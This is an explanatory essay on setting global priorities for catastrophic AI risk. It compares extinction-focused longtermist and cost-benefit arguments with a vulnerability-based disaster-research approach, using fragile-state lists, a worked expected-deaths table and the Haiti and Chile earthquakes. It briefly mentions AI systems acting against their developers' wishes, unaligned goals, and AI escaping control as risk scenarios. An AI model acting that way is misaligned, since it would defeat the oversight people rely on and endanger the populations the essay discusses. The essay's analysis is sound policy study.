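# Whose Risks Count in Setting Global Priorities for Catastrophic AI Threats

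## What counts as a catastrophe, and for whom

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause death, damage or disruption on a very large scale. People could use AI as a weapon, for instance to attack computer networks or design a pathogen. AI systems that hospitals, banks or armies depend on could fail, or AI systems could act against their developers' wishes and nobody manages to stop them. Much of the worry concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build, mainly in the United States and China.

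Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which catastrophic AI threats should come first when money, diplomatic time and skilled people are scarce. Some would give priority to human extinction. Others would start with smaller disasters that would fall hardest on poorer countries (here, those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income), because those countries have the fewest resources to absorb a shock. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values, but much of it comes from the word "catastrophe", which people who study disasters and people who study human extinction use at very different scales.

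### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity

Disaster researchers usually divide risk into components such as hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a study for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines each of these. A hazard is a process, event or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. Exposure means the people, systems and property within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic or environmental conditions that make some people or systems suffer more than others from the same hazard.

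Coping capacity, the positive counterpart of vulnerability, consists of the institutions, money, skills and fallback systems a society uses to limit and repair damage. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) cross-references the two terms. It is an entry in the glossary that accompanies the Sendai Framework, the UN's voluntary agreement on reducing disaster risk for 2015 to 2030.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in customs software that two countries run, and shut the software down in both on the same morning. Both face the same hazard, and the richer country is, if anything, more exposed because it clears nearly all its imports by computer. But it has a clean copy of the system, engineers on call, and hospitals with several weeks of stock. Officials restore the service in two days, and the only losses are a large bill and some spoiled fruit.

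The poorer country has no backup of its cargo-clearance system, and the two people who understood the system now work abroad. The port stays shut for three weeks. Hospitals there buy insulin a month at a time, and the government loses the customs duties from which it pays its nurses, so people who have never used a computer die. A neighbouring country that still clears cargo on paper is unaffected, even if it is also poor.

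The example is invented, but the poorer country's finances are not unusual. *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, a World Bank study of economies with weak institutions or armed conflict, reports that around 70 percent of these economies are in debt distress or at high risk of it, and that tight budgets limit what they can spend on responding to a shock. A government in that position cannot easily pay to recover from an outage.

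The UN defines a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society "at any scale", with human, material, economic or environmental losses, so the closed port counts as one. PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z*, a glossary for people who work on disaster risk, repeats this definition. The definition has no minimum death toll, but researchers who study worst cases do set one.

### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

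Extinction risk is the risk that every human being dies. Existential risk also includes the permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review from the University of Cambridge, trace the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002 he applied it to outcomes that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under either definition, a future in which billions of people live on with no prospect of recovery would count as an existential catastrophe, even if the event that caused it killed few people.

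Global catastrophic risk, the widest of these categories, is the risk of disaster on a global scale, including disasters from which humanity could recover. Researchers have proposed numerical thresholds for such disasters, and these have risen considerably. According to Sundaram and Mani, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković described a global catastrophe as one that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. In 2016 a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, an organisation that works on such risks, set the threshold at the death of at least 10 percent of humanity, and most of the field adopted it. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25 percent, together with severe disruption of critical global systems such as food, within a stated period of years or decades.

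Stauffer and colleagues use the 10 percent figure but call it arbitrary. It is a round number that indicates the scale researchers have in mind, and nobody derived it from a point at which societies can no longer recover. Kemp and colleagues chose the 25 percent figure to separate catastrophes without historical precedent from those people have already lived through, such as the Black Death, and they kept the 10 percent mark for what they call "global decimation". Stauffer and colleagues also report complaints that the usual definition sets no period over which to count the deaths and overlooks wider damage to societies and ecosystems that may itself make a global catastrophe more likely.

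COVID-19 shows how high these thresholds are. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that it killed 6 to 20 million people, around 0.1 percent of the world's population, and that a global catastrophe would have to be at least 100 times larger. (At 20 million deaths, the share is closer to 0.25 percent and the multiple closer to 40, but COVID-19 still falls far short.) The influenza pandemic of 1918 also falls short. Sundaram and Mani give its highest estimate as 100 million deaths, or 5.4 percent of humanity at the time. Under the older threshold of 10 million deaths, however, the 1918 pandemic easily counts as a global catastrophe, and COVID-19 counts on the higher estimates.

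Ten percent of humanity is now a little over 800 million people, and only India and China have that many inhabitants. Any other country could lose its entire population without the death toll reaching the threshold. A country of 20 million people holds about a quarter of 1 percent of humanity. Stauffer and colleagues' definition also includes events that alter humanity's future course, but it is hard to see how the destruction of one small, poor country would meet that test unless the damage spread.

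Researchers set the thresholds to define a neglected subject, not to dismiss smaller disasters. But the thresholds also determine what the literature on global catastrophe examines, and a few countries produce most of that literature. Sundaram and Mani searched a database of academic publications for the two terms and found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 percent of the papers. Authors in southern and south-eastern Asia accounted for 3.6 percent, those in South America for 3.4 percent and those in Africa for 1.1 percent. Sundaram and Mani call their analysis crude because it covers only work in English, and much of the field's output appears on internet forums and in informal documents. Those gaps could change the shares somewhat, but they are unlikely to reverse the gap between Africa and the United States and Britain, whose share is nearly sixty times larger.

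### Fragile states

A fragile state is one that faces severe shocks with little capacity to manage them. Two organisations keep the lists that officials and researchers most often cite, and the lists differ in method, length and purpose.

The World Bank, which lends to governments of poorer countries, kept a single list of fragile and conflict-affected situations until the middle of 2026. Hill, Khadan and Selcuk counted 39 economies on it, home to more than 1 billion people, in *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, the working paper behind the Bank's study of the same name. The last edition, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, had 21 entries under conflict, including Sudan, Ukraine and Haiti. Another 17 were under institutional and social fragility, including Venezuela, Zimbabwe and two very small Pacific island states, Tuvalu and Kiribati.

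In July 2026 the World Bank split the list in two (*Fragility, Conflict, and Violence*, 2026). One list names 24 countries where organised political violence is widespread. It includes a country when at least 20 percent of its people live in districts or provinces with elevated deaths from conflict over the previous year. The other, the Institutional Fragility List, covers countries that qualify for the Bank's loans and grants for the poorest countries and score below 3.0 in its annual assessment of policies and institutions. A country can appear on both lists.

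The World Bank (2026) gave its reasons in a strategy for the years to 2030. The old list was backward-looking because it relied on the previous year's death counts and scores, and low scores predicted violence poorly. Some countries with fairly good scores deteriorated sharply, while many small island states with low scores had weak administrations but no war. The Bank also intends to identify countries at risk of conflict in the next two or three years, but it will keep their names confidential because it fears that publishing them would help cause the conflict.

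This makes sense for a lender concerned with conflict. But for AI risk, the shorter and less prominent criterion, institutional weakness, is probably more relevant. A peaceful island state with a handful of civil servants may be unable to restore its customs system.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, uses a broader measure. Its *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) defines fragility as the combination of exposure to risk and insufficient resilience to manage, absorb or mitigate it. The OECD scores fragility with 56 indicators in six dimensions: economic, environmental, political, security, societal and human. A chapter of the report, *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025), lists 18 of the 177 countries and territories assessed, which the OECD calls "contexts", as extremely fragile and another 43 as highly fragile. These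 61 contexts are home to 2.1 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, and to 72 percent of the world's extreme poor. Fewer than half of the 61 were in armed conflict.

A claim about "fragile states" can refer to anywhere from 24 to 61 countries, and the choice of list can double the population counted. The 61 contexts the OECD rates most fragile hold about 25 percent of humanity, which is also the higher of the two mortality thresholds. A disaster confined to those contexts would therefore have to kill practically everyone in them to reach that threshold.

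Neither organisation built its lists with AI in mind. None of the OECD's six dimensions covers dependence on software, and the Bank's main criterion is deaths in conflict. The lists are a reasonable guide to vulnerability and coping capacity but a poor guide to exposure, because a fragile state may run its payments, ports and hospitals on foreign software or may hardly use any.

### How the dispute arose

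The present argument dates largely from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that governments and companies should treat the danger of human extinction by AI as "a global priority", like pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers of frontier AI, also signed, but leaders of Meta did not.

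The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. In a preamble, the organisation acknowledged a "broad spectrum" of important and urgent AI risks and explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe. In its press release, it also called it crucial to address harms that people around the world already felt, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks. But the statement itself made extinction by AI a global priority beside pandemics and nuclear war without mentioning any other outcome of AI or ranking extinction against them, which raises the question of how much priority those other outcomes should get.

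Over the next three years, the argument moved from laboratories and universities into the United Nations, where poorer countries hold most of the seats. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, listed a high-level meeting on AI governance among the events around the General Assembly in September 2025. A year later, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

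By then, the term "existential" was being used more loosely. Shortly before that session, the Center on International Cooperation notes, the head of the UN spoke of "three existential threats": climate change, widening inequality and AI that escapes control. Inequality would hardly qualify under Bostrom's definition or Ord's, but people ordinarily use the word for anything that can ruin a society. A delegate from a fragile state and a researcher on human extinction can therefore both call for action on existential threats and mean quite different things.

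Four positions have emerged on which AI risks should come first. Some researchers and developers would prioritize extinction, because it would be permanent and would prevent any future generations from existing. Others would start with the people whom a given AI hazard would hurt most and who have the least means to recover. A number of scholars reject this choice because they see local breakdown and global catastrophe as one problem. They argue that one system's failure can bring down others, so a crisis that begins in a weak state can spread beyond it. Many who speak for poorer countries see a greater danger in exclusion, a future in which a few countries and companies own the technology, collect its gains and write its rules.

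## The case for putting extinction first

On the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was "very much greater".

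Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 1 percent of humanity survived, about 82 million people today, their descendants could eventually rebuild. If nobody survived, the rest of human history would be lost too. Parfit thought this was nearly all of it, and compared what has happened so far to a fraction of a second in a day.

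Parfit guessed most people's view correctly, but they do not hold it very firmly. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites a survey in which only 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

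### Future lives and irreversibility

Nick Bostrom put numbers on Parfit's argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which gives 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). Bostrom concluded that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should usually follow a rule he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, since there are clearly other moral ends.

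Bostrom states that the sum assumes lives usually have positive value, two similar lives have twice the value of one, and it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Many people reject the last assumption. On a "person-affecting" view, nobody loses anything by never being born, so extinction is terrible only because it kills the living. The philosopher Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, accepts that his argument fails if that view is right, and spends a chapter arguing that the view is wrong.

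Part of the case doesn't depend on counting future lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project of science, art and better societies. People may also have a duty to hand on what earlier generations left them. And present ideas about what is valuable may well be confused. If so, there is a strong reason to keep humanity's options open until somebody understands the matter better, and extinction would close all of them.

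Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) considers both the loss of humanity's long-term potential and estimates of how likely that loss is. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that most of that figure comes from a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those of the people they are supposed to serve. This is why people who prioritize preventing extinction so often focus on AI.

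### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley sympathise with longtermists, people especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, but think the argument from future lives is the wrong one to give a government. They say it "overshoots", because if losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for a tiny reduction in risk. That would mean raising taxes on consumption, cutting pensions and medical care, and building self-sustaining colonies underground, and voters would throw out any government that tried.

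They use standard cost-benefit analysis instead. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and combine Ord's estimates for AI (10 percent this century), engineered pandemics (3 percent) and full-scale nuclear war (5 percent). The combined risk is at least 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

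Shulman and Thornley next estimate the costs and benefits of a package of measures for the United States, including vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies value lives saved by studying what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years still leaves $646 billion. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

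The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, which is hardly independent evidence. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes on biological threats, so the calculation cannot show what spending on AI alone would achieve.

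Leaving out future people also removes Parfit's reason for treating extinction as special, because if only present deaths count, killing everyone is about 1 percent worse than killing 99 percent. Shulman and Thornley give good reasons for spending more to prevent disasters that could kill billions, but it does not follow that preventing extinction comes before preventing every smaller disaster. A government would have to compare them case by case.

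Some economists arrive at much larger sums. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, models a benevolent planner who discounts the future at 3 percent a year. Even if the probability of doom is only 1 percent, the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. But the model assumes that this spending would make a good outcome certain, which no known AI safety programme can do.

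### A minister's version

Andrew Leigh, a serving minister in the Australian government and a former professor of economics, made the case in a lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He began with a standard formula for social welfare and added one term:

*W* = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The integral runs from the present to infinity, and E denotes an average over possible futures. The added term, S_t, equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a recession, a war or a pandemic, consumption falls and then recovers. After extinction, S_t stays at zero and everything that would have followed is lost. Leigh compared this with Ord's picture of humanity's value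 as a curve over time, in which an ordinary disaster dents the curve and extinction erases the rest of it.

Like Shulman and Thornley, Leigh did not want the case to depend on future generations. He cited the economist Charles Jones, some of whose calculations justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk even if future generations are given no weight. Jones's baseline figure for a purely selfish population is above 8 percent. But Leigh did think future lives matter, and he attacked the usual practice of discounting their value. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, he said, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people now alive.

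Leigh also gave reasons why markets and governments neglect the problem. Future people cannot vote or sue. Any country that reduces the risk protects all the others, so each has reason to leave the work to others, and companies earn more from building capable systems than from building safeguards. People also cannot see when a policy has succeeded, because the disaster does not happen. Leigh thought politics therefore leaned "toward preventing modest disasters rather than avoiding Armageddon".

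His recommendations were modest given his premises. He wanted governments to ask how any new technology affects the yearly chance of extinction, to take prevention more seriously and to work with other countries. He thought Australia would do best by specialising in a field such as biosecurity or cyber security. He set no spending target and did not ask what the money spent on prevention might do for people in poorer countries instead.

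### A worked comparison

Invented figures make that question easier to examine. Suppose AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction over the next decade. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 8.2 million expected deaths. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10 chance of an AI-enabled attack that shuts down hospitals, payments and ports across several fragile states and kills 2 million people. That is 200,000 expected deaths. Extinction is a hundred times less likely but accounts for 41 times as many expected deaths. It would account for more expected deaths than the attack unless its probability fell below about 1 in 41,000.

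A finance ministry, however, needs to know what its money would change. Suppose $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts the extinction risk by a thousandth, from 0.1 percent to 0.0999 percent. That saves 8,200 lives in expectation. If the same sum, spent on backup systems, trained staff and medical stocks in the exposed countries, cuts the regional death toll by a tenth, it saves 20,000, and the ranking reverses. The table shows how the results change when one assumption changes at a time.

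| Assumption changed | Lives saved by $1 billion on extinction risk | Lives saved by $1 billion on the regional disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None (only living people count) | 8,200 | 20,000 |
| Chance of extinction is 1 in 100 | 82,000 | 20,000 |
| The money removes 1 percent of the extinction risk | 82,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of the regional disaster is 1 in 100 | 8,200 | 2,000 |
| Future births count, discounted at 3 percent a year | about 12,500 | 20,000 |
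| All of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count in full | 10 billion | 20,000 |

Future lives do not automatically put extinction first. With a constant 130 million births a year and a 3 percent discount rate, they add only about half to the value of preventing it. Without discounting they overwhelm everything else, and extinction comes first even if each future life counts for only about a millionth of a present one. For anyone who counts only the living, the ranking turns on how much risk a dollar removes, and the figures for that are very soft. Shulman and Thornley's package works out at about $80,000 for each life saved worldwide on their cautious assumption and $16,000 on their preferred one. The invented regional programme costs $50,000 a life, between the two. (GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria.)

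The answer can also change as more money is spent. Shulman and Thornley expect steeply diminishing returns, partly because safeguards overlap. If two measures would each halve a 1 percent risk, whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a percentage point. So preventing extinction might be the best use of the first billion dollars but not of the fiftieth. The comparison also treats the two disasters as unconnected. Anyone who thinks local breakdowns can build gradually into a global catastrophe would credit the regional programme with some reduction in extinction risk too.

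### Who would die

People who put extinction first often regard their position as the impartial one. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, states the principle that no life counts for more or less because of a person's race, sex or nationality, or because the person is born in 1960 rather than 2960. By that standard, extinction is a concern for poorer countries as well as rich ones, because between two-thirds and five-sixths of humanity lives in poorer countries, depending on whether China is counted as high-income under the World Bank's threshold. In the worked example, at least 5.4 million of the 8.2 million expected deaths from extinction would be in poorer countries, compared with 200,000 from the regional disaster, so even someone who cared only about deaths in poorer countries would rank extinction as the larger danger.

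Poorer countries also cannot protect themselves from extinction at home. A backup of the customs system and an extra month of insulin would save lives in the regional disaster, but such preparations are useless if everyone dies. The only remedy is to reduce the hazard itself, which a few companies and governments largely control. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes a similar complaint about advanced AI, that countries worldwide bear the risk while some countries of the "Global North" are mainly responsible for producing it. For someone who puts extinction first, this is a reason to press those countries hard on safety.

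These arguments bear on the size of the danger but don't settle where a dollar does the most good. On that question, impartiality can count against putting extinction first. If a life in a fragile state matters as much as any other, and a billion dollars spent on backup systems there would save more lives than the same sum spent on AI safety research, the impartial choice is backup systems.

### Guessed probabilities

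Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency. ÓhÉigeartaigh says such risks are difficult to estimate because some of the relevant events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and some scenarios involve several dangers interacting. Ord says his figures are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see an element of guesswork in them. Surveys of researchers who publish on AI help less than one might hope, because these researchers know a lot about how the systems work but have no record of forecasting events like this. Leigh cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

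Bostrom replies that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to measure. A cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Even if an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably much greater, and most of the danger may come from that possibility.

This reply is fairly convincing about the size of the risk. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for the century is about 1 percent a decade, so it would have to be about 400 times too high before the regional disaster in the example caused more expected deaths. The reply is less convincing about the effect of spending, for which there is not even a survey. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures in their package, even though people have been studying nuclear weapons for eighty years.

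### Tiny chances of vast losses

Bostrom's largest estimate of the future, which includes digital minds spread across space, is 10^52 human lives. He calculates that even if this estimate has a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Many readers take this result as proof that the reasoning is flawed. A funder who accepted it could never fund a hospital if even a far-fetched scheme to save humanity were available.

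Beckstead calls the extreme form of this "fanaticism", the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He shows that the simplest assumptions supporting his own thesis lead to fanaticism, and that denying it means giving up other principles that seem obvious. He admits he has no solution and suggests that people keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully".

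Any one grant or law would make only a tiny difference to the risk of catastrophe from AI. In the worked example, the risk is 1 in 1,000 and a billion dollars changes it by 1 in a million. The usual defence, that nobody needs tiny probabilities because a 1 in 10 risk would be alarming on any theory, overlooks this. A better defence is to limit how much future lives can count. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund goods that mainly benefit the far future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, only as much as citizens are willing to pay for them. At $5 a year from each American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

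Longtermists disagree about how far to follow Bostrom. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the importance of the far future follows from a much broader set of views than critics tend to assume. But in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok, arguing that many actions can improve the long-term future without reducing existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp doubt that most people would share Bostrom's idea of a desirable future.

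### Lives in rich and poor countries

The passage most damaging to the claim of impartiality is in Beckstead's dissertation. He suggests that most of the good done by saving a life may come from "ripple effects" on later generations, and that these may be larger in rich countries, which have more innovation and more productive workers. He had come to find it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal", though he writes that the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards.

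The qualification at the end matters, and Beckstead adds others. He says he has no great confidence in his overall thesis. He considers only how good the consequences are, and expressly sets aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. On the page before, he also says that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach or whether they are good.

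In 2021 the philosopher Émile Torres used the passage to argue that longtermism favours the rich and reinforces racial hierarchy. Defenders replied that other things are far from equal, because saving a life costs far less in a poor country. They added that people can care about the long term without accepting Beckstead's guess about ripple effects. Some of them still found the passage objectionable as written, and one doubted it even on longtermist grounds, because greater inequality might make the world less stable.

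The passage is no argument against preventing extinction, which would kill people in rich and poor countries alike. The problem arises when someone uses the same reasoning to rank smaller disasters. If the course of the next million years matters most, a famine in a small, poor country matters chiefly for its effect on that course, and 2 million deaths there could rank below a setback to research in a rich country. Beckstead's qualifications limit his own claim but do not rule out that inference.

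Leaving out future people does not entirely solve the problem either. The official value of a life depends on what people would pay for their own safety, and poorer people can pay less. If every government used its own citizens' figure, a global total would count a death in Niger for far less than a death in Norway. Shulman and Thornley avoid this by counting only American lives, while noting that other lives matter morally too. An impartial calculation would have to give every death the same value.

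## The case for starting from vulnerability

Comparisons of expected deaths start from the death toll of each disaster. Many disaster researchers first ask why the same event kills thousands of people in one place and hardly anyone in another, and they attribute the difference mostly to poverty and power. Applied to AI, this approach suggests looking first for the people whom a failure or an attack would hurt most.

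The argument dates from the 1970s. Malm (2023), in *The dialectics of disaster*, recounts that Western researchers after the Second World War explained disasters by extreme physical events and terrain, such as a storm hitting a flat coast or an earthquake hitting a town near a fault. In 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published an article in *Nature* that aimed to take "the naturalness out of natural disasters". Records showed that disasters were becoming more frequent and deadlier. They saw no change in geology or climate that could explain this, so they assumed that earthquakes, storms and droughts were no more common than before. They inferred that people had become more vulnerable, and thought this was because many were getting poorer. The geographer Michael Watts gave a similar account of a drought in northern Nigeria, where households with large herds got through the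 drought while poorer ones were ruined.

### From root causes to unsafe conditions

*At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie, Cannon and Davis, 2003; first edition 1994) sets out this view in a diagram called the pressure-and-release model. It shows people caught, as in a nutcracker, between a hazard and a three-step chain of causes called the progression of vulnerability.

The chain begins with root causes, such as who holds power, who owns land and money, and how the political and economic system works. These are often remote from the disaster in time or distance. *(Re-) conceptualising vulnerability as a part of risk* (Hammer, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), which adapts the model for epidemics, describes root causes as mostly static and hard to change during an emergency. Dynamic pressures are the processes that turn root causes into danger in particular places. The original model's list of these includes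 a lack of training, local investment and press freedom, as well as deforestation and rapid population change and urbanisation. The chain ends in unsafe conditions, such as houses on a steep slope, weak walls, incomes too low to save and the lack of an emergency plan.

Disaster follows when a hazard meets those conditions. "Release" means lowering the pressure by reducing vulnerability, so the same hazard does less harm. Researchers still use the model. *Emergency preparedness and disaster management for primary health care in Africa*, published in May 2026, applies it to clinics that face extreme weather.

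Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an excerpt from the same book, summarise the model in what they call a pseudo-equation:

*R* = *H* × *V*

The risk of disaster (*R*) is the product of hazard (*H*) and vulnerability (*V*), so there is no risk if either is zero. An earthquake is no disaster if every building can withstand it. The formula has no separate term for exposure. Hammer and colleagues consider this a weakness, and later writers usually add the term.

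The excerpt compares landslides in California and Brazil. Heavy rain can wash away an executive's house in Topanga Canyon, near Los Angeles, as well as a shack in Rio de Janeiro. But the executive chose the canyon for the view, can pay engineers to make the slope safer, and probably has insurance and savings. The family in Rio lives on the hillside because that is the closest it can get to work, and it keeps nearly everything it owns in the shack, including the tools it uses to earn a living. The landslide leaves the family poorer and therefore more vulnerable to the next one.

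### Haiti and Chile in 2010

The 2010 earthquakes in Haiti and Chile, about six weeks apart, show how much difference vulnerability can make. The deaths and damage in the table come from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, as reported in Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath*. The magnitudes and energy come from Lovett's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, and the US Geological Survey's ratings of the shaking come from MPR News' *Tale of two quakes* (2010).

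| | Haiti, 12 January | Chile, 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Energy released at the source | 1 unit | about 500 units |
| Worst shaking in towns and cities | "violent" to "extreme" | "severe" |
| Deaths | 222,570 | 562 |
| People affected | 3.7 million | 2.7 million |
| Damage in 2015 dollars | $8.7 billion | $32.7 billion |

Chile lost nearly four times as much property, and Haiti lost nearly 400 times as many people.

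Haiti fits the model well. The root causes include the payments France forced its former colony to make for independence from 1825 onwards, and the dictators who later enriched themselves at the country's expense. A dynamic pressure followed as people moved to Port-au-Prince faster than anyone could house them safely. By 2010 the capital had about 3 million inhabitants, many of them living in buildings too weak to withstand strong shaking. *Features of Child Food Insecurity after the 2010 Haiti Earthquake* cites Ambraseys and Bilham, who suggest that government corruption was to blame for the poor construction. Coping capacity was also low. According to *Post-epidemic health system recovery*, 47 percent of Haitians had no access to health care even before the earthquake. Chile had experienced the strongest earthquake on record in 1960, and Lovett credits its building codes with part of the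 difference in destruction between the two countries.

Haiti's death toll is disputed, but even the lowest estimate is 87 times the toll in Chile. The Haitian government has put the toll as high as 316,000. *Mortality following the Haitian earthquake of 2010* (Doocy, Cherewick and Kirsch, 2013) estimates between 49,033 and 86,555 deaths, based on a survey of 1,200 households in greater Port-au-Prince a year after the earthquake. Wisner and colleagues warn that a government may exaggerate deaths to attract aid or understate them to avoid blame.

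A bigger problem for the comparison is that Haitians faced stronger shaking. Magnitude indicates the energy released at the source, and that energy dissipates with distance. The Chilean earthquake was centred 200 miles from Santiago, while a geologist told MPR News that the ground under Port-au-Prince "shakes like jelly". Vulnerability therefore cannot explain the whole difference in deaths. It probably explains a large part, but these figures cannot separate its effect from that of the stronger shaking.

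The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A model's test scores, like an earthquake's magnitude, describe its power at the source. A modest model that gets into an unprotected hospital network may do more harm than a much stronger one that attacks a well-defended bank.

### When people make the hazard

Wisner and colleagues left technological hazards out of *At Risk* because they wanted to show that people help cause disasters that look natural, and the human role in a chemical leak is already obvious. They still thought vulnerability mattered in such cases, and mentioned the poor families who had settled around the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, before the 1984 disaster.

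They also describe how a useful technology can move risk from one group to another. The high-yield grains of the Green Revolution shifted the risk of drought and flood from commercial farmers to landless labourers, who had lost the use of common land and depended on wages they could lose in a bad season. AI could do the same. If a ministry replaces its clerks with an AI system, it saves money in normal years, but the people who depend on its services suffer when the system fails.

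Malm criticises the pressure-and-release model from the left. The argument of the 1970s assumed that hazards occur at a constant rate. That no longer holds, because burning fossil fuels has made droughts and floods more frequent and more severe. Malm therefore redraws the model so that similar social causes drive both the hazard and people's vulnerability to it. His point matters even more for AI than for the climate, because people create the entire AI hazard. A programme that only strengthened hospitals and ports in poorer countries would leave AI companies free to keep increasing the danger, while the poorest countries paid for defences against it.

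### Fineman's universal vulnerability

The American legal theorist Martha Fineman uses "vulnerability" very differently. In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) and later work, she argues that it is a permanent part of being human, because everyone has a body that can fall ill, age or suffer an accident, and everyone depends on others for long stretches of life. People differ in their resilience, which they get from institutions such as families, schools, employers, hospitals and courts. Because the state shapes these institutions through law, Fineman holds it responsible for whether they serve everyone. She distrusts talk of "vulnerable populations" because it stigmatises some people and encourages the rest to think of themselves as self-sufficient.

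Wisner and colleagues do nearly the opposite. They recognise degrees of vulnerability but reserve the term "vulnerable people" for those at the worse end of the scale. They find vulnerability closely correlated with poverty but don't equate the two.

Suppose an AI system that assigns hospital beds fails on the same night in Denmark and in Zambia. Someone using the pressure-and-release model would look first for the patients likely to suffer most, and would probably start in Zambia. Someone following Fineman would ask in both countries whether institutions had given patients anything to fall back on. Despite Denmark's wealth, the Danish hospital would also have failed its patients if it had dismissed its night clerks and discarded its paper forms.

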